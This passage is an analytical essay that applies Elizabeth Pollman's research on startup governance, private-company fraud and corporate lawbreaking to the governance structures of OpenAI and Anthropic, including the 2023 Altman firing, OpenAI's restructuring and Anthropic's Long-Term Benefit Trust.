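Pollman argues that contracts always leave gaps, even when experienced investors write them. Benchmark had bought early preferred stock in Juniper Financial, an online bank, and believed it could veto changes that hurt its position. A later investor, the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce, then financed Juniper through a transaction structured as a merger. The early investors' combined stake fell from 29 percent to 7 percent, and the amount they would receive first in a sale fell from $115 million to $15 million. Benchmark sued and lost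 because the court read the veto narrowly and found that it did not apply to the merger.

The contract argument works much better for venture funds than for employees of the companies they finance. Benchmark could negotiate better wording next time, but employees rarely can. When the software company Good Technology sold itself to BlackBerry in 2015, most of the $425 million went to preferred stockholders. Employees found their stock was worth 44 cents a share, down from $4.32 a year earlier, and many had already paid tax on the higher value.

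*Adventure Capital* (2024), also by Pollman, accepts that freedom of contract suits startups, but adds that their activities can harm society, including people who are not parties to the contracts, in ways that are difficult to address.

### Weak oversight and private company fraud

Theranos raised $900 million for a blood-testing device that did not work reliably, and Zenefits created software that let its employees cheat on required licensing courses. Both cases are hard to reconcile with scholars' long-held assumption that venture capitalists watched startups closely, which Pollman (2025) calls the "monitoring" model in *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*.

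*Startup Governance* gives two explanations for weak board oversight at startups. First, directors of a young company concentrate on getting a product to market, and later they need its valuation to keep rising so that it can raise more money. They can put off compliance unless neglecting it threatens the eventual sale or stock market listing. Second, venture capitalists need founders to like them. An investor known for confronting founders may lose the chance to invest in the next promising company, as Benchmark's Bill Gurley has complained.

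Independent directors might help, but only about half of thirty prominent private technology companies in a 2017 survey had any. In startups they often serve as tie-breakers between founders and investors. Pollman supports more independence but doubts that it will solve the problem. She acknowledges that nobody knows how common these failures are, because the public mostly hears about the ones that leak or end in legal action.

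Her "Private Company Lies" (2020) is about fraud in these companies. The main federal rule against securities fraud applies to private companies as well as listed ones. But private companies don't have to publish regular financial reports, and their shares don't trade on an exchange, where short sellers could profit by exposing a lie. Sophisticated investors may be able to afford their losses, but employees also hold stock, and patients relied on Theranos's tests. Pollman argues for more public oversight and enforcement.

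Requiring private companies to disclose more would cost young firms money and could reveal their plans to competitors. Federal law already requires some disclosure to employees when a company grants more than $10 million of stock or options in a year. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Credit Karma, a personal finance startup, for withholding this information, which the company had ready but worried about keeping confidential. Pollman recognizes that leaks can hurt a business and that compliance systems become more practical as a company matures.

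Stronger enforcement avoids some of these costs because an honest startup would not have to publish anything new, but it usually comes after people have lost their money. Some Good Technology employees bought stock at $3.34 a share in August 2015, two months after an outside appraiser had valued it at 88 cents. They needed that valuation before they bought, and requiring large private companies to share such appraisals with their employees seems a modest burden.

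### How startups fail

Most startups never reach the stock market, and by one estimate only about 35 percent survive for ten years. Pollman's "Startup Failure" (2023) examines what happens to those that fail. Many avoid bankruptcy court, which can be slow and expensive for a company with few assets. Some sell their technology or the whole business for a low price, and others find a larger company that wants to hire their staff. A startup can also pay its debts and dissolve, or transfer all its assets to an independent person who sells them and pays the creditors, called an assignment for the benefit of creditors.

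These routes help founders and investors move on to other companies, and they support a culture in which an honest failure does not end a career, which makes people more willing to try risky ideas. But the benefits are uneven. If the company in the earlier example sold for only $40 million, the investors would take everything, and employees who had bought shares would lose what they paid. The buyer might offer jobs to the engineers but not the sales staff. A private sale also leaves less of a public record than a bankruptcy, so outsiders may never learn whether the company failed honestly.

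### Companies that set out to change the law

Many companies lobby, but some cannot succeed unless the law changes. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title phrase for any business that makes changing the law a significant part of its plan. Uber, for example, needed cities to accept drivers without taxi licenses, and Airbnb needed them to let residents rent out their homes for short stays.

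Such a company often starts operating in a legal gray area without waiting for permission. It grows quickly, until a ban would anger many voters, and asks its customers for political help. Uber's app connected riders to petitions. In 2015, when New York's mayor proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets, Uber added a feature to its app showing the long waits it said the limit would cause. The city dropped the plan but imposed a cap in 2018. Also in 2015, Airbnb spent about $8 million opposing a San Francisco ballot measure to tighten limits on short-term rentals, and voters rejected the measure.

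This strategy suits companies with plenty of money, good connections and a popular product that can spread fast. It works best in politics rather than in court, and against state and local rules, where a company can win in one city and use that as an example in the next. Venture capital helps because it pays for lobbyists and cheap fares, and because its investors accept a high risk of failure for a chance at a huge return. The strategy would be much harder for a company that needs a federal agency's approval before its first sale.

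Critics worry that these companies escape democratic control. Abbey Stemler made this case in "Platform Advocacy and the Threat to Deliberative Democracy" (2018). By the time officials debate a new service, millions of people may depend on it, and the company can send all of them its side of the argument. But "Lawbreaking as Lawmaking" (2024) argues that regulatory entrepreneurs can also create opportunities for democratic feedback. For example, a city council may not know how many residents dislike the taxi rules until residents have tried an alternative.

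In a summary of their article, Pollman and Barry (2017) concede that such companies will generally use political power for their own interests, and conclude that whether this is good or bad depends on the case. That seems right, but the public feedback favors the companies. Uber's riders could sign a petition with a few taps, while taxi drivers and the neighbors of an Airbnb apartment had no comparable way to organize.

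### Knowingly breaking the law

Some companies go beyond gray areas and knowingly break the law, which even the broadest purpose clause forbids. In *Corporate Disobedience*, Pollman (2019) interprets that ban as expressing the principle that corporations should seek legal change through established and lawful democratic processes. She does not think fiduciary duties enforce this principle well.

If breaking the law makes a startup more valuable, its shareholders have little reason to sue the directors. They may sue after a scandal has cost them money, but that depends on their own losses, not on the harm to the public. Fiduciary law also treats very different acts alike. Pollman gives the example of marijuana businesses, which may openly follow state law while violating federal law. Uber, by contrast, developed a secret tool to evade law enforcement. Pollman offers a framework for telling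 such cases apart. Openness seems an important difference, since officials and voters can respond only to conduct they know about.

Ripken (2024), in *Corporate Civil Disobedience*, is more sympathetic to companies that break a law on grounds of conscience, and argues that their dissent can improve democratic debate. This argument is easier to accept when the company gains nothing from its dissent. When a company would profit greatly from the change it wants, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is acting from conscience or strategy, and its shareholders have no particular reason to find out. Regulators and prosecutors then have to do most of the deterring.

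## What this work implies for OpenAI and other AI companies

Pollman has said little in public about AI companies. Her fullest comments come from a podcast interview in the summer of 2026, which ECGI's *Dissecting the Architecture of Corporate Power with Elizabeth Pollman* summarizes. She thinks Apple and Microsoft still largely answer to the corporate governance machine, the combined pressures that make listed companies put shareholders first. At Meta and SpaceX, founders hold shares with extra votes, so other shareholders have little power over them. The leading AI developers have invented hybrid legal structures, but Pollman thinks they share the main feature of founder-led companies, which is that a very small number of people make the decisions and answer neither to scattered shareholders nor to outside regulators.

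Pollman thinks even fines of billions of euros may be just a cost of doing business for companies this large. She expects more pressure from employees, who are hard to replace and can leak what they know, and from lawsuits over copyright, defective products and the harm that chatbots do to users.

Pollman does not appear to have commented publicly on OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, its restructuring, Elon Musk's lawsuit against it or the stock market listing of its rival Anthropic. Applying her scholarship to those events therefore requires inference, and she might disagree with some of the conclusions.

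### How OpenAI's structure changed

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 so that it could "benefit humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in *Silicon Sovereigns*, 2025). Training large models soon cost far more than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors and employees accepted terms that put the mission ahead of their profits.

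On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal authority to fire him. But most of the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion earlier that year, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

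In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), which the nonprofit would partly own but no longer control. Legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees objected in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. Altman told employees that the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general's offices (Fortune, 2025).

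The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received a 26 percent stake and kept the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The attorneys general agreed not to object, on several conditions. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

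Under OpenAI's internal framework, a group of employees assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates, rather than the safety committee, ordinarily decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they may be supervising their own work. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

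### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is also a PBC, but it has no nonprofit parent. Its founders created a Long-Term Benefit Trust with seats for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. When Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, the founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

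Although the founders can outvote every other shareholder, they cannot choose most of the board. The trustees can replace most of its members but depend on the board to run the company. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing the trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees, which may have protected the mission or made the trustees less independent. Frazier had also seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

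### Does a mission bind if few people can enforce it?

Pollman's history of the purpose clause suggests that a mission binds a company most firmly when outsiders write and enforce it, as state legislatures and courts once did. The conditions on OpenAI partly revive that practice, since two state attorneys general negotiated the terms and can go to court if OpenAI breaks them. However, both are elected, and their successors may have other priorities.

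Shareholders can also enforce a PBC's balancing duty in court, but suing requires a 2 percent stake, which very few could afford at OpenAI. During Musk's trial, defense lawyers cited a value of roughly $200 billion for the nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. If that figure represents the nonprofit's 26 percent stake, the whole company is worth about $770 billion and a 2 percent stake about $15 billion.

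The stake Anthropic's shareholders need in order to sue fell sharply when the company went public, because Delaware lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue if they hold $2 million of its stock. A charity or a wealthy critic could quickly buy that much. They would probably still lose, since the statute protects directors' balancing decisions much as the business judgment rule would. But if a judge let the case proceed, the shareholders could demand internal documents, which might be more useful to them than winning.

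Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, sued Altman and others, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that lawyers had doubted from the start whether a donor can sue when a charity changes course. The defense also argued that Musk's gifts were too general to create a charitable trust, and that OpenAI had spent them years before the three-year deadline for suing. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland rejected the case in less than two hours because Musk had filed it too late. Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission.

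A deadline like this makes a company's mission particularly hard to enforce, because companies tend to abandon their missions gradually. A donor who sues after the first small change has little evidence of harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting for better evidence.

According to Lawfare, the open letter's signers objected that the original plan would have left key decision-makers without a "primary fiduciary duty" to put the charitable mission first. The final terms give the signers much of what they wanted on safety and security, but less on other matters. For example, OpenAI's directors could balance the mission against profit when deciding how much to charge hospitals in poor countries. Michael Dorff, a corporate law scholar, saw some value in the PBC form because its charter makes the company's commitments public, but he too wanted the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit's mission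 enforceable.

The letter also fits Pollman's recent work with Mariana Pargendler. *Engines of External Governance* (Pargendler and Pollman, 2026) argues that nonprofits have become some of the most important outside influences on how companies are run. When one method is blocked, nonprofits try another, such as lobbying, lawsuits, shareholder proposals or public shaming. The opponents of OpenAI's plan had no votes in the company and little prospect of suing it, so they went to officials who could act. Their success is good evidence that people without enforcement rights can still help hold a company to its mission, although nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the letter itself contributed.

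Outsiders could object to the December 2024 plan because it was public, but decisions about releasing models mostly aren't. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little. A safety committee that asks hard questions can look the same from outside as one that approves everything. A published record of how often OpenAI's committee demanded changes, and whether executives made them, would be strong evidence of whether the mission constrains the company. So would a court case in which an attorney general enforced one of the conditions against the company's wishes.

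### Should people with no financial stake overrule investors?

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, are wary of giving anyone this power. They compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In all three, investors supply capital without having the final say over how managers weigh the mission against profit, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026). Fried and Reiter thank Pollman, among many others, for comments on the paper, but that doesn't mean she agrees with it.

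When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. In response, several American states pulled pension money out of Unilever. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales, and the independent board sued Unilever. Unilever's shareholders bore most of the cost of a dispute over a policy they had not chosen.

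The Ben & Jerry's case shows that mission guardians can be expensive, and that a contract dividing power between them and the owners may not settle the dispute that arises, as in Pollman's example of Benchmark and Juniper Financial. But the case is a weaker guide to what happens without guardians, because few people outside the company would have suffered if its board had done nothing. If an AI company releases a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals' computers, most of the victims will have no contract with the company and no shares in it.

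Defenders of shareholder primacy would leave such harms to regulators. In the ECGI interview, however, Pollman described companies' political power as the most important structural obstacle to making them accountable, because they are so involved in writing the rules meant to limit the harm they do. An AI company that lobbies over safety laws is one example. This influence over regulation gives some reason to want a check inside the company as well.

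Pollman would not necessarily welcome the guardians. She objects that too few people hold power at AI companies and that hardly anyone can hold them to account, and five trustees are also a small group. Fried and Reiter worry mainly about guardians who do not answer to investors, while Pollman also worries about executives and founders, and about accountability to the public as well as to investors.

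It also matters whom the guardians represent. In her work on constitutional rights, Pollman wants judges to identify the people whose interests a corporation's right protects. "Humanity" is too large to consult, and its members disagree about nearly everything an AI company might do, from advertising to military contracts, though they mostly agree that they don't want a catastrophe. Guardians therefore seem easier to justify when their power covers a few severe dangers rather than the whole business. The conditions on OpenAI come close to this, since they give the mission absolute priority only on safety and security.

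A venture fund, whose lawyers read the documents, can fairly be said to have agreed to all this when it bought its shares. That claim is less convincing for someone whose retirement savings are in an index fund that will buy Anthropic's stock automatically. Pollman made this argument about corporate political spending in 2009. Anthropic's shareholders are better off in one respect, because the company described the trust in its prospectus, while companies often don't disclose their political spending.

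OpenAI's foundation, unlike Anthropic's trustees, has a financial stake in the company it oversees. If the foundation's stake is worth $200 billion and its safety committee blocked a model, a resulting 5 percent fall in the company's value would leave the foundation with about $10 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors might reasonably hesitate, even if none of them would lose money personally. Aprill thinks that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Fried also argues that the 2025 conversion leaves the underlying problem unsolved, according to Fortune (2026).

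Three companies are too few for a statistical answer. A more useful test would be a case in which guardians held back a model and a rival released a similar one. If the rival's model did serious damage, the guardians' decision would look wise. If it did none, investors could estimate how much money the delay had cost them. With only one case, though, the outcome might still be due to luck.

### Can the structure survive the need for money and staff?

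Sam Altman's removal and reinstatement at OpenAI in November 2023 are the best evidence that a company's structure can't keep it from drifting toward profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats his reinstatement, under pressure from Microsoft and the staff, as a sign that such drift can happen whatever the structure. A speaker on Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?* calls the board "toothless". The directors had the power to remove Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay and work for his replacement.

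However, the board gave employees only a vague explanation, and the later review did not find that safety was the reason for the firing. Employees who rejected the firing might have accepted a delay to a model that their own colleagues considered dangerous. The crisis shows that the legal power to fire someone is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about whether staff would support a well-explained safety decision.

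In 2023, OpenAI's employees constrained the board that was supposed to protect the company's mission, which qualifies Pollman's view that employees are one of the few real constraints on AI companies. Her startup research suggests one reason: employees who hold stock share some interests with investors. OpenAI's staff were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many were also loyal to Altman, so money can't be the whole explanation. Employees have power because their talent is scarce, but they may use it for or against the mission.

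The need for capital puts slower pressure on a company's mission. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. Lund and Pollman's theory would predict this, since changing a company's legal form doesn't change the markets around it. But similar behavior doesn't prove that the structures have failed. Executives may sincerely believe that they can only make AI safer by building the best models, in which case the same decisions usually serve both mission and profit. Decisions where the two conflict are better evidence of whether the structures work.

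Such decisions could be costly. Lévesque cites Anthropic's share prospectus, which reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about $3.7 billion a month. If the board delayed a model and sales fell by a tenth for three months, the company would lose about $1.1 billion in revenue. Anthropic could survive that, but the delay would do more damage if customers did not come back, or if investors expected more delays and charged more for the next round of capital.

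Going public changes these pressures without removing them. A hedge fund can't take over Anthropic's board, because the trust appoints the majority and the founders control the vote for the rest. The company still needs a high share price, since it pays employees partly in stock. But Pollman's account of why startups go public suggests that listing also reduces the pressure from employees. They can usually sell shares in a listed company a few at a time, so they have less reason to revolt over a decision that threatens one big payout.

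Some legal scholars have proposed amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. OpenAI already has a similar committee, but a general rule would stop investors and engineers from escaping such oversight by moving to a competitor. The rule would have to apply in every state, or a company could incorporate where it didn't. The committee would also depend on executives for its information and couldn't act on problems it didn't know about. Former OpenAI directors testified at Musk's trial that Altman had misled them, Fortune reported.

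80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes OpenAI's safety committee as having "teeth" but asks whether it will use them. The committee might, for example, hold back a profitable model for six months. If the company could still raise money, most of the researchers stayed and the committee's members kept their seats, that would be much better evidence of the committee's power than anything in the charter. If the researchers left for a rival and the foundation replaced the committee, the outcome would resemble that of 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and most of its members were replaced after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.
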